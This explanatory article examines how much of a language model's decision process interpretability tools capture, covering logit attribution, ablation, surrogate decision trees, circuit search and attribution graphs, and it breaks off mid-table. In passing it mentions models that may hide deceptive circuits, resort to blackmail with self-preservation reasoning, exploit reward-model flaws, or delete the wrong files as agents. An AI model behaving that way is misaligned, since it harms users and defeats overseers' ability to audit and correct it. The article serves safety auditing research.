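# How Much of a Model's Decision Process Does an Interpretability Tool Capture?

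## What a trace of a model's decision shows and what it can leave out

Interpretability is the study of how artificial neural networks arrive at their outputs. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the billions of numbers inside a network, so its developers can inspect every one and still not know why it gave a particular answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to explain a network's internal computation in terms a person can follow. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, consider it most needed when outputs alone cannot settle a question, such as whether a model is hiding an intention or lacks a capability.

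A trace is an account, produced by any tool, of the internal steps by which a model produced an output. Some traces are wrong, and experiments can expose steps the model never took. Omissions are harder to catch, because every step in a trace can be right even though the computation that determined the output is missing. Someone reading such a trace learns something true about the model but may still draw a false conclusion.

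### From text to a score for the next token

ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants run on transformers, a network design from 2017. Given a text, a transformer scores every possible next token. Tokens are the units the model cuts text into, usually words or pieces of words.

Each token first becomes a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers that encodes the token and its position. Each layer of the network then adds its result to this vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes it as a shared channel, where every component takes its input from the stream and adds its result back for later components to use.

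Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. A head computes how much weight to give the current token and each earlier one, then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the stream. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time. They expand the vector into a longer one, apply a nonlinear function to each entry, shrink the result back to the original length, and add it to the stream. Much of the model's recall of facts seems to happen in the MLP layers.

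After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. Each product is a number called a logit, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains as a score for how likely that token is to come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

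Because every layer adds to the stream, the final vector is a sum, and so is each logit:

*logit of a token = contribution of the input vector + contributions of all attention layers + contributions of all MLP layers*

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) sets out this sum and splits it further, into what each attention head carried over from each earlier token. The formula ignores layer normalisation, a rescaling step whose size depends on everything in the stream. Even an exact split proves little, because the parts add up to the whole whether or not anyone has understood what they do. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) makes this point about its own exact decomposition, which it calls "an accounting identity".

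### Features, circuits and ablation

A single neuron, which is one entry in an MLP layer's vector, often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore tend to look for features, which are directions or units in a model's activity that stand for something a person can recognise, such as the colour blue. Barez and colleagues say that a feature's activity should predict the presence of its concept, and that changing this activity should change the related behaviour. A feature can meet both criteria without being the model's only representation of that concept. For example, researchers have found a direction that steers models towards or away from refusing requests, but other structures that also affect refusal may remain undiscovered.

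A circuit is a subset of a model's parts and connections that researchers say carries out a behaviour. In the best-known example, a model given the sequence A B C A B should continue the repetition with C. In a small two-layer model, one attention head marks each position with the token before it, so the position of C is marked with B. At the second B, a head in the next layer gives high weight to the position with that mark and raises the score of C. Together, the two heads are enough to produce the behaviour in that model, though larger models use more parts. Some circuit studies look for the parts that reproduce a capability over a whole set of prompts. Others trace how the features active on a single prompt lead to a single output, often using an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others.

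Ablation is the standard experiment on such parts. The researcher replaces a part's activity with zero, an average, or its activity on another input, then runs the rest of the model. If the output changes, the part mattered. However, a poorly chosen replacement can make the test uninformative. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, one such choice for about a thousand attention heads meant that the test could not distinguish the proposed circuit from a random set of heads.

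### Accuracy, coverage and decisiveness

A trace is accurate to the extent that the steps it names exist in the model and work as described. Its coverage is the share of the computation behind the behaviour that it accounts for. A part of the computation is decisive if changing it would change the output that matters. Ablating the parts in a trace helps check whether the trace is accurate and whether those parts are decisive, but it does not reveal parts that nobody thought to test.

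The step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer can be accurate but incomplete. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes a hypothetical function that computes the number 42 by way of 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14. These intermediate values are correct and the computation needs them, but they do not reveal the rule that turns one into the next. A different function could compute two numbers at a time and write down only one of them, leaving a record that is correct but omits half of the steps.

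An explanation can match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model produced them, because two different algorithms can return the same answers on every input anyone has tried. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match as well.

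Even careful studies of small networks have produced incomplete explanations. In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe research on networks that learned group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. Chughtai and colleagues proposed an explanation of the learned algorithm in 2023. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that both were incomplete and gave a broader explanation that included them. These were toy models that specialists had studied closely. Explanations of commercial models are normally incomplete, because far more of the computation goes unexamined. The survey gives the hypothetical example of an audit that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports no deception circuit, when the circuit may be in the other 70%. There is not yet an agreed way to measure such a percentage.

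### Why a share of the score is not a measure of decisiveness

Suppose that a model gives a certain answer only if the answer's score reaches 1.5. This threshold would usually be the logit of the strongest rival token, which the example holds fixed. The answer scores 3.0. A trace correctly describes two paths that contribute 0.9 and 0.3, and the remaining 1.8 comes from untraced activity. Removing both paths leaves a score of 1.8, so the model still gives the same answer. Removing the untraced activity instead leaves 1.2, which is below the threshold, so the answer changes. The trace is therefore an accurate account of two paths that the answer did not depend on.

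Even when a tool traces more of the activity, the untraced part can still change the answer. If the traced paths now supply 2.4 of the 3.0 and the untraced activity supplies 0.6, coverage is 80%. With a threshold of 2.5, removing the untraced activity leaves 2.4, which is below the threshold, so the answer still flips. The table adds one more case, with the same 80% coverage and the old threshold.

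| Traced | Untraced | Threshold | Coverage | Score without traced part | Score without untraced part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 40% | 1.8, answer stands | 1.2, answer flips |
| 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 80% | 0.6, answer flips | 2.4, answer flips |
| 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 80% | 0.6, answer flips | 2.4, answer stands |

The last two rows differ in their margin, which is the score minus the threshold. The margin is 0.5 in the middle row and 1.5 in the bottom row, and removing a part flips the answer when that part contributes more than the margin. Coverage doesn't depend on the threshold, so it can't show which row a model is in. If the margin were 0.01, removing an untraced 1% of the score would be enough to flip the answer.

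This matters at the levels of coverage researchers reach. Barez and colleagues estimate that a typical circuit explains 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour it describes. Variance explained differs from a share of one score, but both leave open what the remainder does. Shares are also hard to interpret when some contributions raise the score and others lower it. If traced paths add 4.0 to an answer's score and untraced activity subtracts 1.0, the traced share of the total is 133%, and the trace omits the activity that lowers the score.

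Unlike the parts in the example, later layers in a transformer respond when an earlier part is removed, because they take their input from the stream. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) therefore distinguishes a part's direct effect from its total effect. The direct effect is the change in the model's output when that part changes and all others keep their old values. The total effect, which ablation measures, is the change when the others can respond.

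A component's direct effect on a model's answer can differ greatly from its total effect, which includes its influence through other components. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) examined how the language model Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. Among the 45 components with the highest direct effect on the correct answer, total effects followed direct effects "only somewhat". The top two by direct effect had much smaller total effects, while one attention head had a large total effect that ran mostly through other heads.

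Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, found a sharper mismatch in two reward models, which score other models' answers during training. A reward model outputs a single number, so the split into each component's contribution is exact and easy to read. Nadaf ranked 64 components by contribution, then swapped each one's activity between a preferred and a rejected answer and ranked them again by how much the score moved. The correlation between the two rankings would be close to 1 if contribution predicted effect, but it averaged −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in the other. On one pair of answers about helpfulness, the last MLP layer made the largest contribution, 5.60, but swapping it did almost nothing. Swapping the first MLP layer, whose contribution was unremarkable, moved the score by 30.31. Nadaf's explanation is that parallel paths make up for the loss of a late layer, while nothing downstream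 can repair damage to an early one. The test used only one pair of answers for each of three qualities, so the exact correlations deserve little weight. Still, none of the six comparisons showed the strong agreement needed to use contribution as a substitute for removal.

### Three levels at which coverage can fail

In the score example, the model outputs a single token, and the trace leaves out part of the computation behind it. Most technical work on coverage is about missing computation within a single output, because a researcher can at least compare the trace with the rest of the model's activity on the same input.

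A trace can also cover only some of a model's outputs and inputs. According to Barez and colleagues, most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of one specific token, and behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to summarise. A circuit that suffices on the test examples may also fail on edge cases. The survey proposes to measure this kind of coverage as the fraction of inputs on which intervening on the circuit has at least some minimum effect. This is useful, but as in the score example, an intervention can change the score without changing the answer. With the minimum set at 1.0, the traced paths in the first row of the table would count as covering that input, because removing them lowers the score by 1.2, even though the answer stays the same. The fraction also applies only to the kinds of input in the test set.

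A trace of one model's decision leaves out the most when that model is part of a system of many steps, tools and models. An AI agent plans, calls tools, reads the results and acts again, so a failure may come from the whole run rather than any single output. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which one model splits up a task and stores interim results in a shared memory, and another model calls the outside tool. If a stored result is wrong, a perfect trace of the second model would show it using that result correctly but would not show the earlier error that decided the outcome of the run.

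*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared kinds of explanation on agent benchmarks, including a set of airline customer-service tasks. Methods that score the influence of each factor could show which general traits went with success, but they did not reliably locate what went wrong in a particular run. A language model that checked the execution logs against a list of faults did better. In those checks, losing track of the current state was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. However, logs record only actions and tool results, not what happened inside the model between them.

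The first step in judging a trace is to choose which decisions the explanation must cover, since good coverage of the wrong decisions is of little use. The next is to examine the trace itself, often an attribution graph, and account for its gaps. Further tests check whether the circuit is enough on its own and whether the model has backup routes. Tools that turn internal activity into words need a separate check for what the words omit. Trials on models whose hidden cause the testers already know show how often a tool misses such a cause, and they help set an upper limit on what it could have missed elsewhere. The last step is to use that limit to judge how far a safety decision may rely on a partial trace.

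## Choosing which decisions the explanation must cover, with decision trees as the example

An insurer that uses a model to process claims may want to know how the model handles claims in general, or why it escalates a few of them to a human investigator. An explanation can answer the first question well without answering the second. Before reading an explanation, a reviewer should know which decisions it is meant to cover and how the researchers sampled them, including any they tried to explain and gave up on.

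Stand-in models are the simplest example. A stand-in is a simpler model that researchers train to imitate another model's outputs, and the usual choice is a decision tree. A tree is a series of questions about the input, such as whether a claim exceeds £5,000. Each answer leads either to another question or to a leaf, which holds the tree's output. A person can follow the whole path, and because both models give an output on every case, researchers can easily count how often the outputs match.

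### How to extract a tree from a network

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) describes TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree by querying a trained network. The network first labels its own training examples, so the tree learns the network's answers rather than the correct ones. The tree starts as a single leaf. At each step the algorithm picks a leaf, tries questions that could divide its cases, and keeps the one that best separates the network's answers. Ordinary tree-building algorithms run short of examples in the deeper branches, so TREPAN generates new cases that fit all the answers on the path so far, and the network labels those too. Craven and Shavlik required at least 1,000 cases for each choice of question and allowed at most 15 questions per tree.

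Fidelity here is the share of test cases on which the extracted tree gives the same answer as the network. It differs from accuracy, which is the share on which the answer is correct. Across four datasets, fidelity ranged from 85.7% on a DNA-recognition task to 95.9% on congressional voting records. The extracted trees were also more accurate than trees that standard algorithms learned directly from the data.

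A formula determines which leaf TREPAN splits next:

*priority = share of cases that reach the leaf × (1 − fidelity at the leaf)*

Suppose 40% of cases reach one leaf, where the tree matches the network 95% of the time, and 2% reach another, where it matches only 50% of the time. The priorities are 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02 and 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.01, so the algorithm works on the common leaf first. That is the right order for raising overall fidelity, but the tree may reach its limit of 15 questions before the algorithm gets to the rare leaf.

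Bastani, Kim and Bastani refined the approach in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017). They fitted a statistical model to the training inputs and drew new cases from it for every branch, again giving more weight to branches that many cases reach. Their trees had higher fidelity than those of the standard algorithm CART on every problem they tried. They also argued that a tree that approximates a model well "mirrors the computation performed by the blackbox model".

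Their own stability test makes it doubtful that an extracted tree mirrors the steps of the original model's computation. They extracted ten trees for the same diabetes-risk task and compared them in pairs, node by node. On average, 52% of the nodes matched when the algorithm drew 2,000 cases per choice, and 67% matched with 20,000. Trees that test different conditions cannot all mirror the steps of one computation, and perhaps none of these did, because the original model was a random forest, which takes a vote among many trees.

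### High fidelity with most escalations missing

Suppose the insurer's model handles 10,000 claims and escalates 250 of them. An extracted tree gives the same answer as the model on 9,700 claims, so its fidelity is 97%. But the tree escalates only 50 of the 250 claims that the model escalates.

| | Tree escalates | Tree does not escalate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model escalates | 50 | 200 | 250 |
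| Model does not escalate | 100 | 9,650 | 9,750 |
| Total | 150 | 9,850 | 10,000 |

The tree escalates 50 of the 250 claims that the model escalates, so its fidelity on those claims is 20%. It also escalates 100 claims that the model does not, so two thirds of its escalations are mistaken. A tree that never escalated anything would explain none of the model's escalations, but it would agree with the model on 9,750 claims. Its overall fidelity would be 97.5%, higher than that of the extracted tree.

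For two-way decisions, Bastani and colleagues used a measure called F1, which ignores the cases that neither model escalates:

*F1 = 2 × shared escalations / (tree's escalations + model's escalations) = 100 / 400 = 0.25*

An F1 of 0.25 is a much better warning than a fidelity of 97%. The insurer can also compute fidelity separately for each class. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, notes that Moradi and Samwald did this for unbalanced data, using either the model's outputs or the true labels to define the classes. Grouping claims by the model's outputs shows how well the tree reproduces the escalations that happened. It does not help explain why the model missed a fraudulent claim, because that claim is among the 9,750 it did not escalate. To study missed fraud, the insurer has to group claims by their true labels.

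Rare decisions also need deliberate sampling. A random sample of 200 claims would contain about five escalations, too few for a useful estimate. The insurer would learn far more by checking 100 escalated claims and 100 others, and reporting a separate result for each group. Neither sample would cover claims designed to fool the model.

### Rudin's objection and the replies

A tree with 97% fidelity is wrong about 300 claims, and the tree does not show which ones. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that this is a reason not to rely on such explanations at all. According to Rudin, an explanation cannot match the original model perfectly, because it would then equal the model and nobody would need the original. If it matches 90% of the time, 10% of the explanations are wrong, and a user who cannot tell which ones has no grounds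 to trust any of them.

Rudin argues that developers should use models that people can read directly. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the proposed rule that people should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives only after proving that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but according to Rudin, a three-rule model based only on age and past crimes predicts equally well.

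An explanation can match a model exactly, so the claim that explanations must be wrong is too strong. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes a 2020 method by Vidal and Schiffer that turns any random forest, or any similar combination of trees, into a single tree that gives the same output on every input. The method finds the smallest such tree, but even that may be too large for a person to read. Checking whether a given tree matches a forest on every input is also NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Where an exact, readable tree does exist, the developer could follow Rudin's advice and deploy the tree instead of the forest.

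*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies that scientific models also leave things out and still help people understand the world. It adds that interpretable models are simplifications too, since they only approximate whatever they predict. On this view, an approximate explanation is useful as long as people know where it departs from the original. That condition is reasonable, but an overall fidelity figure does not meet it, because it does not show the insurer that the tree fails mostly on escalations. The comparison with interpretable models is also weaker than it looks, because an interpretable model makes the decisions itself, so anyone who reads it learns how the system decides, even if the model is wrong about the world.

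The dispute is especially sharp in medicine, where *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) finds that pessimism about post-hoc explanations now prevails. One criticism it reports is that these explanations can have their own biases, which may make bias in the medical model harder to detect.

Rudin's alternative works best for structured data with meaningful variables, such as criminal records. Nobody has a readable list of rules that can write software or hold a conversation, so anyone judging a language model must work with partial explanations.

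### Why the same answers can have different reasons

Rudin's second objection, which would hold even if fidelity were 100%, is that a stand-in can reproduce a model's outputs from different inputs. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS scores, found that it depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race as well. Rudin points out that race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, and that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. A linear stand-in could therefore give weight to race even if COMPAS never used it, so ProPublica could not tell from its model whether COMPAS did. Rudin would call such models "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

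The same thing could happen to the insurer. Suppose the model escalates claims with missing receipts, and most of those claims come from one region. A tree that splits on region will agree with the model on most past claims. To find the difference, the insurer can add the missing receipts to a claim, leave the region unchanged, and check whether the tree and the model still agree.

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind with language models as stand-ins for other language models, because outside researchers often study an open model in the hope of learning about a closed one. They gave eleven models 3,270 questions with two possible answers, deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time, and measured how far each deletion shifted a model's preference between the answers. For the median pair of models, one model's preferences accounted for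 72% of the variation in the other's, but the shifts in its preferences after deletions accounted for only 45% of the variation in the other's shifts.

Some of that gap arises because models often agree by both being right. The gap narrowed when Chlenski and colleagues separated the questions by correct answer, and it reversed on questions that both models answered correctly. Even so, 45% is a weak basis for applying one model's explanation to another. Attention patterns were nearly the same across the open models, but this similarity didn't strengthen the case, since one model's attention typically accounted for less than 1% of the variation in another's reactions.

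A stand-in can also miss what makes the original model worth using. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted simple stand-ins to networks that predict a number. Some followed their network closely but predicted the real outcomes worse than linear models trained directly on the data. This loss is not inevitable, since Craven and Shavlik's trees did better than trees trained directly on the data, but we can't tell from fidelity alone whether it has happened.

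### Which prompts a language-model study covers

Unlike the insurer, which has a fixed list of claims to count, researchers who study a language model have to choose their prompts, and their method works better on some than on others. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs, which they built from a more readable copy of the network. The graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published case studies from the successes and described these as "undoubtedly a biased sample".

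The quarter is a rough estimate of how often the tool was useful. The graphs explained a smaller share of the model's computation, since even the successful studies captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. If auditors trace 40 of the insurer's escalations and make sense of 10, they can report on those 10, but they cannot assume that the other 30 worked the same way, because whatever made those 30 graphs unreadable may be connected with how the model handled the claims.

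One of the case studies has this problem on a small scale. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit", were active before it began the second line. They found such features in about half of the poems they investigated. For the other poems, we can't tell whether the model did not plan its rhyme or the tool had no features for the planned words.

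### How the choice of inputs changes the circuit

A different set of prompts might also have led to a different circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) tested this with a copying task. The model receives a sequence of random words in which the same five words appear twice, and it has to predict the word that followed them the first time. The researchers kept this rule fixed and varied only how common the words were in the model's training data. They used four frequency bands and a mixed control set, with three samples of each. For each sample, an automated search removed every connection whose ablation barely changed the output. Across five models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, this produced 75 circuits.

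Most of the difference between circuits from different bands came from the search rather than from the words. In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared on average 37% of their combined connections, and two circuits from the same band shared only 39%. Connections that appeared in only one band's circuits also helped on the other bands. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added them to the core that all bands shared, accuracy on the other bands rose by 81 to 97% as much as accuracy on the band they came from. Connections that appeared for at least three of the five bands recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy in every model except the smallest.

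To check that the tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models on a task with two rules: copy a word from the prompt, or recall a memorised answer. The first token determined which rule applied. Ablation confirmed that six of the models used different parts for the two rules. In those models, the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

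Two different circuits may be samples of the same mechanism, and a single circuit may be one of many that would work. But a circuit found using one kind of input can perform poorly on another. In the largest model, circuits found using rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, while circuits found using common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. The rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the connections needed for common words. On a second task, making verbs agree with their subjects, the advantage was reversed in four of the five models. No simple rule for choosing search inputs will work for every task, so researchers have to test each circuit on every kind of input in scope.

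Measured accuracy also depends on how strict the test is. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the connections that the search had selected. A looser and more common test keeps every outgoing connection of any part in the circuit, which inflated the accuracy of the shared core by 22 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model. They advise running at least three searches, or at least five for models with a billion or more parameters, and keeping the connections that most of the searches find. Their evidence comes from one family of small models and two narrow tasks. Their search also kept or removed each connection at all token positions together, so it could not show whether different positions relied on different connections.

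### Choosing 20 tokens in a run of 50,000

In a long agent run, choosing which tokens to trace becomes the main problem. Suppose an agent produces 50,000 tokens and ends by deleting the wrong files, and researchers trace 20 of those tokens, or 0.04% of the run. Anthropic estimated in March 2025 that understanding the circuits for one prompt takes a few hours, even when the prompt is only tens of words long. At two hours per token, one person would need a working week for 20 tokens and about 50 years for all 50,000. Better tools and help from AI can reduce the time, but researchers will still have to choose which tokens to trace.

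Choosing tokens at random is unlikely to find the cause. If five of the tokens were decisive, 20 random picks would have a 0.2% chance of including at least one of them.

Tracing only the final command is also not enough, because the mistake may lie earlier in the run, as with the wrong result in Zhu and colleagues' shared memory. If the agent wrote down the wrong folder name at token 8,000, for example, researchers need to trace that token too.

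They can find such places by dividing the log into steps, such as model calls, tool calls and memory writes, and estimating how much each step changed the outcome. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) scores a step by running the agent onward from that point many times to estimate the agent's chance of success. If 18 of 20 runs succeed when started just before step 12, but only 6 of 20 succeed when started just after it, step 12 is worth examining. An estimate from 20 runs can easily be off by ten percentage points, so a small drop is weak evidence that a step mattered.

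*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) also uses resampling, in which researchers draw a step's action again from the same agent and let the run continue. It rejects removing the step because that puts the system into a state it would not normally reach. As with a model's components, a step can have a large total effect but almost no direct effect, and the note at token 8,000 could be such a step.

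But reruns soon stop being comparable with the original. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) studied web-browsing agents by removing the action an agent had chosen at its first step and letting it continue. At the next step, the agent chose the same action as in the original run in only 28% of pairs, and the pages reached in the two runs shared about half their words. From then on, swapping internal activity between the runs cannot isolate the part that made the difference, because the model is working on different pages. Researchers can still compare how often the reruns fail, then trace the original run in detail at the point where the runs separate.

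A single step may contain hundreds of tokens of written reasoning, and the most alarming sentences may have little influence on the decision. *Thought Branches* (2025) resampled the reasoning of models in a scenario where they could resort to blackmail, and found that sentences about self-preservation had a negligible effect on the final decision. A model may repeat a deleted idea later, so the method also counts how many deletions it takes to remove the idea for good. *Thought Anchors* (2025) found that, in two models, sentences that set out a plan or deal with uncertainty had more influence than sentences that calculate or recall facts. In the file-deletion run, a sentence such as "I'll clear the old folder first" would therefore be a better candidate to explain than a calculation of free disk space.

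Important computation can also happen at tokens with no obvious content. In the couplet, the features for possible rhymes were active at the line break before the second line. Lindsey and colleagues found that changing these features affected the last word only when they made the change at that position. They also often found features for harmful requests at the line breaks between a user's message and the model's reply. Researchers who skip line breaks and punctuation could miss these features.

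A reasonable split of the 20 tokens is 12 from the steps where resampling changed the outcome most, including the line breaks just before them, 3 from the final command, and 5 at random from the rest of the run. The random tokens are included because resampling cannot expose a tendency that is present in every continuation. Lindsey and colleagues found such a tendency in a model trained to exploit flaws in reward models. Features for those flaws were active in every conversation, whether or not the flaws were relevant. Five random tokens could reveal features that are always active, but they would probably miss a rare cause.

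The researchers should choose this division before they start and report all 20 attempts, including the graphs they could not understand. This still covers only one run, so if the agent deletes the wrong files in one of every 500 runs, they also need to sample other failed runs, which may have gone wrong at a different step.

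## Reading an attribution graph and accounting for its gaps

Researchers can use Anthropic's circuit tracing method to investigate what led a model to produce a chosen token (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, *Circuit Tracing*, 2025). They train a more readable copy of part of the network, fit the copy to one prompt, and draw an attribution graph of how the copy's features led to the token. Each stage leaves something out, and the graph shows only some of the missing activity, as error nodes. Even a tidy graph may therefore lack the step that determined the answer.

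### Training a readable copy of the MLP layers

The sparse autoencoder, an older tool for finding features, is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activity at one point from a few active features. It describes what the activity contains, but not how an MLP layer changes it. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, again using few active features, so researchers can put it in place of the layer.

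Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reproduce the MLP output of that layer and all later ones:

*feature activity at layer ℓ = JumpReLU(encoder weights at ℓ × residual stream at ℓ)*

*copied MLP output at layer ℓ = sum, over features at layer ℓ or earlier, of activity × the feature's output vector for ℓ*

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

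*reconstruction loss = sum over layers of (copied MLP output − real MLP output)²*

*sparsity loss = λ × sum over features of tanh(c × combined length of the feature's output vectors × its activity)*

Tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the sparsity loss roughly counts the active features. The constant c controls how soon the function levels off, and λ controls how much accuracy is lost in training to keep fewer features active.

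The copy does not reproduce all of the model's activity, and researchers call the missing part "dark matter". For a small 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, 30 million features with an average of 235 active left an error of 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues attribute part of the dark matter to transcoders that are too small to have a feature for every concept the model represents.

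Larger transcoders reduce the error, but their features also tend to be narrower. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, so a feature that seems to be for saying "during" covers only some of the contexts in which the model says it.

The labels people give features are another source of error. Addition is a rare case where researchers can check a label completely, because they can run every sum of two numbers below 100. Ameisen and colleagues did this and found numerous mistakes in the labels they had based on ordinary text. For example, they had labeled one feature as representing any sum ending in 5, when it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Nobody can list every input that might activate a feature for refusal or deception, so mistakes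 in those labels are harder to find.

### Fitting the copy to one prompt

Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder produces a replacement model. In the 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These prompts came from varied text and were limited to cases where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excluded easy tokens. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports a similar figure, 59%, for a transcoder Goodfire trained on GPT-2 Small.

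These figures suggest that the dark matter, the activity that the features fail to reproduce, can determine the model's answer. The replacement model leaves this activity out, and its most likely token differed from the original model's on half of the test prompts. The share would probably be lower for ordinary text, where predictions are more often confident and so harder to change. Errors also compound, because each layer of the replacement model works from the imperfect output of earlier layers. Running the replacement model on the prompt under study is still a useful check, because if it gives the same answer as the original, the missing activity isn't needed to produce that answer.

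Attribution graphs use a local replacement model, a version of the copy that fits a single prompt more closely. Researchers run the original model on the prompt, record the transcoder's error at every layer and token position, and add those errors back as constants. They also freeze the scaling factors in layer normalisation and the attention patterns, which are the weights that attention heads give to earlier tokens.

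The local model then reproduces the original model's output exactly, because the researchers have added a correction for the features' errors. The match therefore isn't evidence that the two models work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point and diverges from it further away.

Freezing makes the interactions between features linear, so the influence of one node on another is a simple product:

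*edge from s to t = activity of s × weight from s to t*

Edges start at an input token's embedding (its initial vector), an active feature or an error node, and they end at a feature or an output logit. The edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a backward trace that reaches one stops there.

In one of the paper's examples, the 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their first letters, then to features for saying "DAG". "National" has little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this word mainly affects where the model attends, an effect the graph cannot show.

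### Calculating completeness and replacement

Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence comes from readable nodes rather than errors. To compute them, the researchers take the absolute value of each edge and scale each node's incoming edges to sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its scaled edges, and a node's influence on the logit is the total strength of all paths from it to the logit. If the matrix A holds the scaled edges, then B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I gives the influence between every pair of nodes.

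*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines the scores as follows:

*completeness = share of inputs that come from features or embeddings, with each receiving node weighted by its influence on the logit*

*replacement = share of end-to-end influence that runs from embeddings to the logit through features only*

Consider a graph with one feature:

| Receiving node | Input from feature | Input from embedding | Input from error | Influence on logit |
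|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Feature | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

*completeness = (1 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.6) = 0.625*

*replacement = 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.40*

The replacement score equals the total influence of the embeddings, as Ameisen and colleagues state. The completeness score depends on giving the logit a weight of 1. Without the logit, only the feature's inputs would count, and the score would be 0.50.

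Completeness is higher because it gives partial credit for the feature, which counts as a readable input to the logit even though half of its own input is unexplained. Replacement traces each path back to its start, and here 60% of the influence starts in an error node. The replacement score of 0.40 is more relevant for a reviewer who wants to know which words in the prompt led to the answer.

The gap between the completeness and replacement scores tends to grow with path length. If every node received 80% of its input from readable nodes, 64% of the influence would remain after two edges, but only 41% after four. On an example graph for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Per-layer transcoders, which produce longer paths, scored a similar 0.78 for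 completeness but only 0.37 for replacement.

Because the scores use absolute values, they don't show whether untraced activity supports or opposes the answer. Suppose the edges into the logit are +6 from the feature, +1 from the embedding and −3 from error, for a total of 4. Changing the error edge to +3 would raise the total to 10 but leave the scores at 0.625 and 0.40. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative. That would remove the −3 and raise the replacement score from 0.40 to 0.57, even though the graph explained nothing more. The scores also don't account for the margin, so like any share of a logit, they cannot show whether the missing part was decisive.

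More seriously, the scores only cover influence that the graph represents:

| Stage | What it can leave out | Visible in the graph? | Lowers the scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning features | Activity the features do not reproduce | Yes, as error nodes | Yes |
| Freezing attention | Why the model attended to a token | No | No |
| Drawing active features only | Features whose suppression mattered | No | No |
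| Copying outputs | Steps the original takes but the copy skips | No | No |
| Pruning | Nodes and edges with less influence | No | Only if recalculated after pruning |

### What pruning and grouping remove

A graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so researchers remove most of it before they read it. The default settings keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the logits, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. For one acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues list the effect of different thresholds, counting pruned nodes as errors:

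| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
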